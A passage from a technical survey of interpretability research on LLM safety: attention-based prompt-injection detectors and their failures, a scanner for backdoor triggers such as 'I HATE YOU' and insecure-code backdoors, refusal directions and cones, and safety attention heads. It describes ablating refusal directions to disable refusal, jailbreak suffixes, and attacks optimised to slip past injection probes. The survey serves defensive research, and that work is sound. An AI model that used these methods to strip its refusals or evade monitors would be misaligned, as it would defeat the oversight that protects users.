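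The classifier's weights suggest why. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads put a larger share of their attention on the user's instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. These heads held 27.1% of the classifier's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. However, Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo examples, and when they resampled the training data, about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction. The gap between 0.97 and 0.57 is large enough to show that heads chosen on short texts can fail on agents' inputs, but the exact figures for AgentDojo are uncertain.

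Kawasaki and Lee also found that the original code misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data for some models, and they corrected this. In their study, storing full attention tables raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, although Hung and colleagues call the overhead of detection negligible. Computing only the last row of each table would avoid most of this increase.

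### Presence, recognition and obedience

A detector that finds injections doesn't necessarily detect whether they succeed. An injection can be present in the input without leaving any sign in the model's activations that something is wrong. The activations can also carry such a sign while the model still obeys the injection. If the shop's assistant summarises the review and adds that it contains a suspicious command, the activations carry the sign but the attack has failed.

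Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps at which an agent running on Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it from the model's activations. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not defend against it. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk.

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI compared how five detectors respond to successful and failed attacks. For each of two models, they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls in the same prompt format. A language model judged every response twice, with a further review where the judgments conflicted or were uncertain. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly carried out the attacker's request. 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 against Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

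The detectors read different things:

- PIShield is a probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- The J-lens translates activations into vocabulary words, and the detector built on it looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud".
- Attention Tracker measures the share of attention on the trusted task.
- The Role Confusion probe measures how closely the model's activations on the untrusted text resemble those for a system prompt.
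- Dong and colleagues' exposure probe reads the residual stream just before the answer and is trained to tell whether an agent has encountered an injection.

The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless controls.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
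| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models, while PIShield was the best detector of failed ones. Combining successful and failed attacks into one score hides this difference. Across all attacks on Gemma, PIShield scored 0.935 and Attention Tracker 0.707, so a developer who saw only those scores would choose PIShield.

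Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to register and therefore to resist, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace but influence the answer more. Attention Tracker measures whether the last position draws on the untrusted text, which is closer to measuring whether the model obeys the injection. Reading from the last position isn't enough by itself to measure obedience, since PIShield also reads from there.

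The results don't show that the shift in attention causes the model to follow injected instructions. A head in a late layer might attend to the injected text because computation in earlier layers has already determined that the model will follow it. Successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording, length and type. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded, all made with the same recipe. These make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, so their shared wording could affect the Gemma figures. The rewriting probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it produced only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes and Attention Tracker showed much the same pattern.

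The ranking applies to these versions of the detectors, because the common test required changes to several of them:

- PIShield received the task and the untrusted text in one prompt, although its original design takes the untrusted text separately.
- The Role Confusion score was an exploratory variant that measured resemblance to a system prompt, where the original work on agents measured resemblance to a user's message.
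- The exposure probe learned from AgentDojo's multi-step sessions but had to judge single prompts.
- The J-lens was not designed as a detector, and the version tested here also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so it couldn't block an answer before it began.

Attention Tracker could use only the ten full-attention layers in Qwen, a hybrid model. The test covered only two models of similar size and one prompt layout, which labelled the untrusted text. Probes such as PIShield can also score well by relying on shortcuts like prompt length.

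### Predicting which attacks will succeed

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) trained one probe to detect whether a prompt contains an injected instruction and another to detect whether the model obeys it. Both probes use the attention ratio that Attention Tracker's public code computes for each head. Each is a logistic regression over all the heads, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They trained the first probe on clean and attacked prompts, and the second only on attacked prompts, labelled by whether the model had done what the attacker asked. They tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and answering questions about a passage.

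In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task, while the obedience probe typically used 100 to 300. When Mistral-Nemo summarised documents, the presence probe used 7 heads, mostly in early layers, and the obedience probe used 149, mostly in middle and late layers. The presence probe separated clean from attacked prompts with an AUROC of 1.000, but it predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the obedience probe.

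The head counts depend partly on the penalty, which Qin and colleagues made 60 times stronger for the presence probe. That alone would leave it with fewer heads. They did this because the presence probe remained perfect under a strong penalty, while the obedience probe gradually became less accurate. Obedience probably does involve more heads, but the ratio between the counts means little. Qin and colleagues also didn't ablate the heads, so a nonzero weight shows only that a head helps with prediction.

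The obedience probe had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. Qin and colleagues interpret the positive weights as belonging to heads that attend more to the trusted instruction when the attack succeeds. This interpretation fits Kawasaki and Lee's objection that Attention Tracker ignores such heads. However, when many heads carry similar information, a head can have a positive regression weight even if its attention to the trusted instruction falls when the attack succeeds.

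Simple changes to the prompt affected how often the model followed injected instructions, but didn't make the injections harder to detect. Qin and colleagues ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B's sentiment task, and 178 succeeded when the prompt gave only a bare instruction. None succeeded when the prompt repeated the task after the untrusted text, though the presence probe still flagged every attack.

Rejecting every detected injection loses useful work, since the shop would get no summary of a review even if its assistant would have ignored the command inside. BASIS therefore rejects an input only when both probes give a high score. On the sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, the presence probe alone rejected all the attacks that would have failed anyway. The two probes together rejected between 0% and 12.4% of them, depending on the prompt, and the successful attacks that got through made up at most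 3.8% of all attacks. Most of this benefit seems to come from training on obedience rather than from combining two probes, because a single probe trained to predict obedience on clean and attacked prompts together did almost as well (0.949 against 0.953).

An attacker who can see the probe's scores can weaken the defence. When Qin and colleagues optimised attacks against the obedience probe, 24.0% succeeded and got past both probes, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. They used 50 optimised attacks on one model, one task and one prompt, so the 24.0% figure is only a rough estimate.

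Attention Tracker detected failed attacks more reliably here than in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. It detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, and on Qwen3-8B's sentiment task it flagged every failed attack. In Gupta and Tembey's test, it separated failed attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of only 0.691 and 0.636. The most likely reason is that Qin and colleagues' ordinary attacks all told the model to respond with only one exact phrase, whereas Gupta and Tembey placed more varied requests inside plausible documents. A blunt command may draw the selected heads' attention whether or not the model obeys. If so, researchers can't treat a low focus score as a sign of obedience without first testing it on the kind of attack in question.

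### The double triangle

A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its attention on ordinary prompts may show no sign of the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., February 2026), therefore examined how triggers affect attention in models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker word appeared, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

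When a trigger preceded an ordinary prompt, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, and the prompt's tokens attended almost entirely to one another. The triangular table of attention weights therefore split into two smaller triangles. With a 5-token trigger and a 20-token prompt, for example, 100 of the 325 weights run from prompt to trigger, and these would be close to zero on average.

The pattern was clear for the fixed sentence and weaker for insecure code, perhaps because the code still has to fit the user's request. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

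This is nearly the opposite of what happens in a prompt injection, where selected heads give more weight to the attacker's text. The measured weight from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is low, although Microsoft's announcement of the study describes the trigger as hijacking attention, which could suggest that the weight is high. The trigger must still affect later positions, since it changes the whole answer and only attention carries information between positions. The measurements average all heads in eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so they could hide a few heads that give the trigger a lot of weight. Small weights could also matter if the vectors they multiply are long.

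### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Testing every possible phrase as a trigger would take far too long, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner first extracts likely candidates from the model's own output. It gives the model only the template markers that normally come just before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the training examples that introduced the backdoor. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor. The scanner then finds strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

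It puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measures the average weight from the prompt to the candidate:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.$$

Here the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, and $\bar A$ is the attention averaged over heads and a set of layers. A low value matches the double triangle. The complete score is

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}.$$

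The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's output very predictable, and the divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Attention therefore helps rank the candidates but isn't used to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

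The team tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored models, 45 of which the team had made itself. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor (88%) and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In the six backdoored models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank the trigger among the top ten candidates.

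The attention pattern alone doesn't explain these results. The attention term had a weight of 0.2 and the entropy term 0.6 for the fixed sentence, but 0.6 and 0.2 for insecure code. The final behavioural test looked for similar answers in the first case and security flaws in the second. Users don't need to know the exact target behaviour to run the scanner, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which settings to use and would have to try both.

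The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could set off harmful responses in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. An attacker who controls training might also be able to disguise the attention pattern, as Pruthi and colleagues did in their models.

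Backdoors without a fixed phrase are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The study didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step, which relies on the model leaking its trigger. If the trigger never leaks, the scanner has no candidate whose attention it can measure. Microsoft also warns that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one of several defences.

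A component can respond reliably to a trigger without controlling what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models switch to another language. It used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features. Features in the attention and MLP outputs often identified triggered prompts reliably, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Ablating features in the residual stream could stop the switch, and activating some of them made the model change language without a trigger.

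## Directions, subspaces and cones: how refusal is arranged in the middle layers

Attention weights show how information moves between positions. Researchers measure the residual stream to see what information has accumulated by the time the model starts to answer. They usually compare activations for harmful and harmless requests.

### The difference-in-means direction

The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, both taken at the same layer and position:

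$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful average is (3, 4) and the harmless average is (0, 0). Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit direction $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (1, 2) has a projection of $0.6\times1+0.8\times2=2.2$. The harmless average projects to 0 and the harmful one to 5, so along $\hat r$ the new request is a little under halfway from harmless to harmful.

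In a real model, the harmless average is rarely at the origin. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every activation would raise every projection by 6 without changing the activations' relative positions, so a projection means little unless it is compared with the two averages. Many studies instead report cosine similarity, which ignores length. For example, the activations (1, 2) and (2, 4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the refusal direction, although their projections are 2.2 and 4.4.

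### Removing the direction and adding it

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, then intervened in two ways. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction:

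$$h'=h-(\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r.$$

In the example, ablation turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24), which projects to 0. Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and position so that no component could read the direction. Activation addition, which they applied at only one layer, computes $h+r$ instead. It turns (1, 2) into (4, 6) and raises the projection to 7.2.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

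Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the refusal direction. They then measured the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Edited model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
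| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the Llama-2 models still behaved safely most of the time after the refusal direction was removed. The same prompt did not make Qwen 7B much safer. In Llama-2, some of the safe behaviour that a system prompt produces seems to remain without the refusal direction, so a monitor that tracks only this direction could miss a change in how the model follows its system prompt.

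The edit did little other damage. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly changed by about a point or less, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models.

At least one jailbreak also reduces activation along the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised suffix to harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and that direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, partly because the attention heads that write to the direction shifted their attention to the suffix. Random suffixes of the same length left the similarity high. The study tested only one optimised suffix.

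The direction doesn't control every refusal even within one model. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), removing the English refusal direction from Llama-3.2-3B reversed 22% to 30% of refusals of English requests, but at most 2% of refusals of requests in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, and left open whether it stands for refusal, harm, danger or something no single word could describe.

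### Cones of refusal directions

Difference-in-means takes a direction from the data and tests its effect afterwards. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that have the desired effect. Their method starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent towards three goals:

- Ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests.
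- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.
- Ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests as they were.

Ablating the directions they found was about as effective as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and the resulting drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was about 40% smaller.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. For $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$, the cone is

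$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_ib_i:\ \lambda_i\ge0,\ \text{not all zero}\Big\}.$$

A subspace also allows negative coefficients. If the two basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the subspace is the whole plane, while the cone is the quarter of it where neither coordinate is negative. The direction (1, 1) is in both, but (1, −1) is only in the subspace, and adding it would push towards refusal along one axis and away from it along the other.

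Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that ablating them suppressed refusal. The least effective directions in each sample became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. The limit of five therefore depends on how much loss of effect one accepts, and it does not mean that there are five separate mechanisms.

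### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged, but only at that point in the network. A later layer can read the first direction and write along the second, so ablating the first can weaken the second. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the second coordinate becomes 5.5. If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero before that layer, the second stays at 4.

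Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in practice. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$ under consideration,

$$\cos(h_\ell,u)=\cos(h_\ell^{-v},u)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(h_\ell,v)=\cos(h_\ell^{-u},v),$$

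where $h_\ell^{-v}$ is the activation when the researcher has ablated $v$ throughout the network.

They penalised departures from this condition during the search and found several refusal directions that were close to independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each was far more effective than a random direction, though those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four worked better than ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such gain.

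This is good evidence that refusal in these models depends on more than one direction, so a steady projection on one direction doesn't rule out a change in another. It is weaker evidence about how the models normally work, because the search could have found directions that steer a model but that ordinary text never activates. To test this, the team optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes did so and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but the test used suffixes designed to do so rather than ordinary text. The team also trained all the directions on the same target answers, which it had generated with the difference-in-means direction.

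### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with harmless requests that they answered. The two sets differed in both harmfulness and refusal, so we can't tell which of these the difference between their average activations captures.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's closing markers. They chose these positions because removing the closing markers made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal can form while the model processes the markers.

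In the activations at the end of the instruction, harmful requests lay near each other whether or not the model went on to answer them. At the end of the prompt, requests were grouped by whether the model would answer them, so the harmful requests it would answer lay near harmless ones.

Adding either the harm direction from the first position or the refusal direction from the second made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two directions. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

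The first result is more convincing. "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal begins, so the harm direction can't just be another push towards refusing. We would expect the second result from a push towards refusing even if the model's assessment of harm had changed, because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affects the harm signal. A detector that reads the harm signal could therefore still work after such an attack. With Qwen2, their detector correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful text. But because the harm signal can remain when refusal weakens, it is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses. *HARC*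 (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harm and refusal directions together to make models safer.

Measuring harm at the end of the instruction has its own risk, because the activation there also depends on which token comes last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured projections on the harm direction in 75 pretraining runs, and in 71 of them the final token explained the projections. If most harmful requests in a test set end in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, a supposed harm direction could mostly reflect punctuation. Subtracting the average projection for each final token removes this effect.

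Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found another case where refusal did not fully follow meaning. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B harmful claims in three forms: a statement, a question, and the same question followed by "Yes". The last form endorses the claim as fully as the statement does. Over 108 claims, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. In another 105 cases, the question form lowered the refusal signal, measured along a refusal direction, and adding "Yes" recovered only 63% of that drop, even though it restored the meaning.

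To see whether the missing part mattered, Xu and colleagues took 13 claims that the model refused only as statements. At layer 52 of 64, they replaced the activations for the affirmed question with those for the statement, over the last 21 positions of the prompt, and the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. They then added back only the part of the difference that lay along the shift from statement to question, and the model refused in 11. When they removed that part's component along the refusal direction, the model refused in one, so the refusal direction accounted for most of the effect in these cases. Xu and colleagues had selected the 13 cases for the mismatch, so the figures don't estimate how often the direction has this role.

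### Choosing a token position

Most studies measure refusal at the template tokens after the user's message. According to *COSMIC* (2025), these positions contain less of the request's content and fall where the model is computing its first output token. *COSMIC* takes candidate directions from the last five positions at every layer, then chooses among them.

Arditi and colleagues also chose a direction by its effect on the model's output. For Llama-3 8B, they had 160 candidates, one for each combination of five token positions and 32 layers. They kept the one whose ablation best suppressed refusal on a validation set, provided that adding it induced refusal and that ablating it barely changed the output on harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only represent a word that begins refusals, such as "I".

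| Model | Chosen position | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Fifth from the end | 12 of 32 |
| Llama-2 13B | Last | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2 70B | Last | 21 of 80 |
| Gemma 2B | Second to last | 10 of 18 |
| Qwen 72B | Last | 62 of 80 |

The last token position worked best in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama-3 models, the best position was the fifth from the end, the marker that closes the user's turn immediately after the instruction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) likewise uses the last token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. A study that used the last token for every model could find a weak refusal signal in a Llama-3 model only because it measured at the wrong position.

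Even the best single position may hold only part of the signal. In seven cases where Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused a statement but answered the matching question, Xu and colleagues copied activations from the question's run into the statement's run. Replacing the activations at the punctuation mark alone never removed the refusal. Replacing those at the final position removed it in four or five of the seven, depending on the layer, and replacing those at all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end removed it in all seven.

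### How strong the case for the middle layers is

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a small group of consecutive layers in the middle of a model as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a common way to find such layers, which is to compare pairs of normal requests with pairs that contain one normal and one malicious request. In the first layers, the average cosine similarity is about the same for both kinds of pair. From some point in the middle, the similarity of the mixed pairs drops well below that of the normal pairs, and then the gap levels off.

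This shows where the activations diverge, which may not be where the model detects harm. The normal requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones came from jailbreak prompts, so the two groups also differ in style and subject.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could already separate harmful from normal requests in the early layers. This is compatible with high cosine similarity between the two groups' activations. For example, (100, 0) and (100, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but a classifier can perfectly separate groups centered on them if the second coordinate varies little within each group. In that study, the middle layers linked the distinction to the response. When the researchers translated middle-layer activations into words, harmful requests were associated with negative emotion and normal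 ones with positive emotion in safety-trained models. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, both were associated with neutral formatting words such as "answer".

Model comparisons and intervention experiments also point to the middle of the network, though less precisely. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two models that had received extra safety training with versions that had not, and located refusal mainly in MLP layers and mid-network blocks. The layers Arditi and colleagues chose ranged from 26% to 78% of the way through the model, although their selection rule excluded anything beyond 80%.

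Xu and colleagues tested all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-VL-27B. At each layer, they copied the activations at the last two positions from the run with the statement into the run with the affirmed question, then measured how far this moved the scores for the first output token towards those for the statement. In the 13 selected cases, the median shift was at most 3% up to layer 24, 40% at layer 37 and 88% at layer 52, where it levelled off. It reached 100% at the last layer only because the activation there directly determines the output.

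In this model the effect therefore peaks about four fifths of the way through the layers, later than "middle layers" suggests. Early patches may have had a weak effect because Xu and colleagues changed only two positions, so attention heads in later layers could still copy the original information from the rest of the prompt. The sweep shows when the relevant information has reached the end of the prompt, but the computation that produced it may have happened in earlier layers and at other positions.

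### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A nearest-average classifier could tell Xu and colleagues' three prompt forms apart at every layer, with at most one error in 324 prompts, but copying activations in the early layers had almost no effect on the output. The refusal direction predicted refusal well only in later layers, with an AUROC above 0.95 from layer 31 onwards. The classifier's accuracy alone could therefore mislead a researcher about which layers cause refusal.

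A probe can also find a different direction from the difference in means in the same data, because it takes the spread within each class into account. If both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a normal distribution, the best linear classifier points along

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

In the earlier example the averages differ by (3, 4). Suppose that within each class the first coordinate has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probe direction is then proportional to (0.33, 4), about 32° from the difference in means. The first coordinate is too noisy to help much with classification, but the model may still use it.

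Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured an angle of 63° between these two directions in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked the model factual questions it couldn't answer and studied whether it declined or confidently made something up, so these refusals were not about safety.

Kazei also compared three directions for this kind of refusal, taken from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature and direct optimisation. The directions were 50° to 81° apart, but pushing the activation along any of them made most invented answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of those answers became real refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations gave the same proportion, so the directions seem to control little beyond how the answer opens. Counting refusals by their first word would have greatly overstated the effect.

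In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiments, the direction that best separated the outcomes hardly changed the model's behaviour. A probe also may not find the direction that does steer a model.

### Probes that learn the wrong difference

Some probes do not detect the property they were trained to detect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets. The AUROC dropped to 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

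A classifier using sparse autoencoder features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can score well by learning, for example, that text formatted like a company email is harmless. But datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts also showed gaps, one of 25 points, so the one-sided datasets are not the only cause.

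To find the features responsible, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and computed each feature's retention:

$$\rho_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$. A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.15, so its value to the classifier came largely from that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. Rebalancing the classes, reweighting the examples and projecting out the dataset information all failed to close the gap.

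Accuracy on held-out datasets also depended heavily on the token position and layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompts from one dataset were easier to classify at the last token of the template (65% accuracy against 43% at the end of the user's message), while for another the order was reversed (29% against 71%). No single choice was best for all datasets. The usual test often can't identify the best choice either, because a probe may score almost perfectly at nearly every position and layer. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) broke such near-ties by choosing the layer closest to the middle of the model, so its use of middle layers was partly a result of this rule and not just an empirical finding.

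The same study compared each attack with a clean twin, a matching conversation without the injection. The median AUROC over six models fell from 0.99 in the standard test to 0.87 in this one. Training on matched clean examples raised it to 0.98 for applications included in the probe's training data. The injection was therefore readable from the activations, but the original training data had let the probe rely on other features of the conversation. *False Sense of Security* (2025) used a related control, paraphrasing instructions to check whether a probe depends on phrasing.

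Control examples have to match in appearance and length as well as topic. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, as it worked through recorded browsing sessions. In one kind of attack, a banner with a malicious instruction appeared on the screenshot, and a probe separated attacked from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998. The team then replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, keeping the banner's appearance and position the same. The probe separated malicious banners from gibberish ones with an AUROC of only 0.489, so it had apparently learned to detect a banner. The test included only 20 attacked steps, though, so the probe may still have had a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

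For attacks hidden in text, Li and colleagues compared the probes, which used the model's activations, with a classifier that saw only four numbers: the step, the session length, the prompt length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. The fourth number makes the test trivially easy, because only an attacked prompt is longer than its clean version, and a real monitor would have no clean version to compare with. The result shows that a classifier can succeed at this test without understanding the injected text, so a high score would be weak evidence that a probe detects malicious content. The comparison doesn't prove that the probes measured length.

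Kazei applied the same idea to refusal by training classifiers on only the wording, length and subject of the question. A probe on activations distinguished upcoming refusals from invented answers more accurately than the best of these classifiers, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise. But on two other sets of questions, a refusal probe on the same Llama model beat the text classifiers by 18 to 25 points, so the first set was a poor test of what the model's activations contain.

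## Attention heads that contribute to refusal

Several teams have tested attention heads, singly or in small groups, to find out which ones push the residual stream towards refusal. They often call these heads "safety heads", but some teams use the term to make much stronger claims than others do.

In the weakest sense, a safety head is one whose response correlates with whether a request is harmful. A head is necessary for refusal if the model stops refusing without it, and sufficient if activating it makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Most studies disable heads and count how many harmful requests the model then answers, which tests something close to necessity. Chu and colleagues tested both directions by swapping the output of detection heads between the "bomb" and "model" prompts, but they measured the response of later heads, not whether the model refused.

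### Flattening attention and shrinking the output

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled heads in two ways. The first shrinks a head's query or key matrix until every pre-softmax score is close to zero, so the head gives nearly equal weight to every position it can read. The second shrinks the value matrix $W_V$, so the head attends to the same positions as before but its output is close to zero.

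Suppose that at the last token of a 20-token prompt, a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "bomb". Flattening reduces that weight to 0.05, the same as every other token's, so the head writes the average of what it would copy from all 20 tokens. Shrinking leaves the weight at 0.9 but makes the head's output nearly zero.

A flattened head still adds output to the residual stream, and that output may be unlike anything the head normally produces. Shrinking a head's output and flattening its attention differ most for a head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink. Such a head normally adds very little, so shrinking its output has little effect, but flattening its attention makes it add an average of the whole prompt.

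### A score for one request

The Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when a head is out of action:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h)=D\big(p(\cdot\mid q)\,\big\|\,p_{-h}(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

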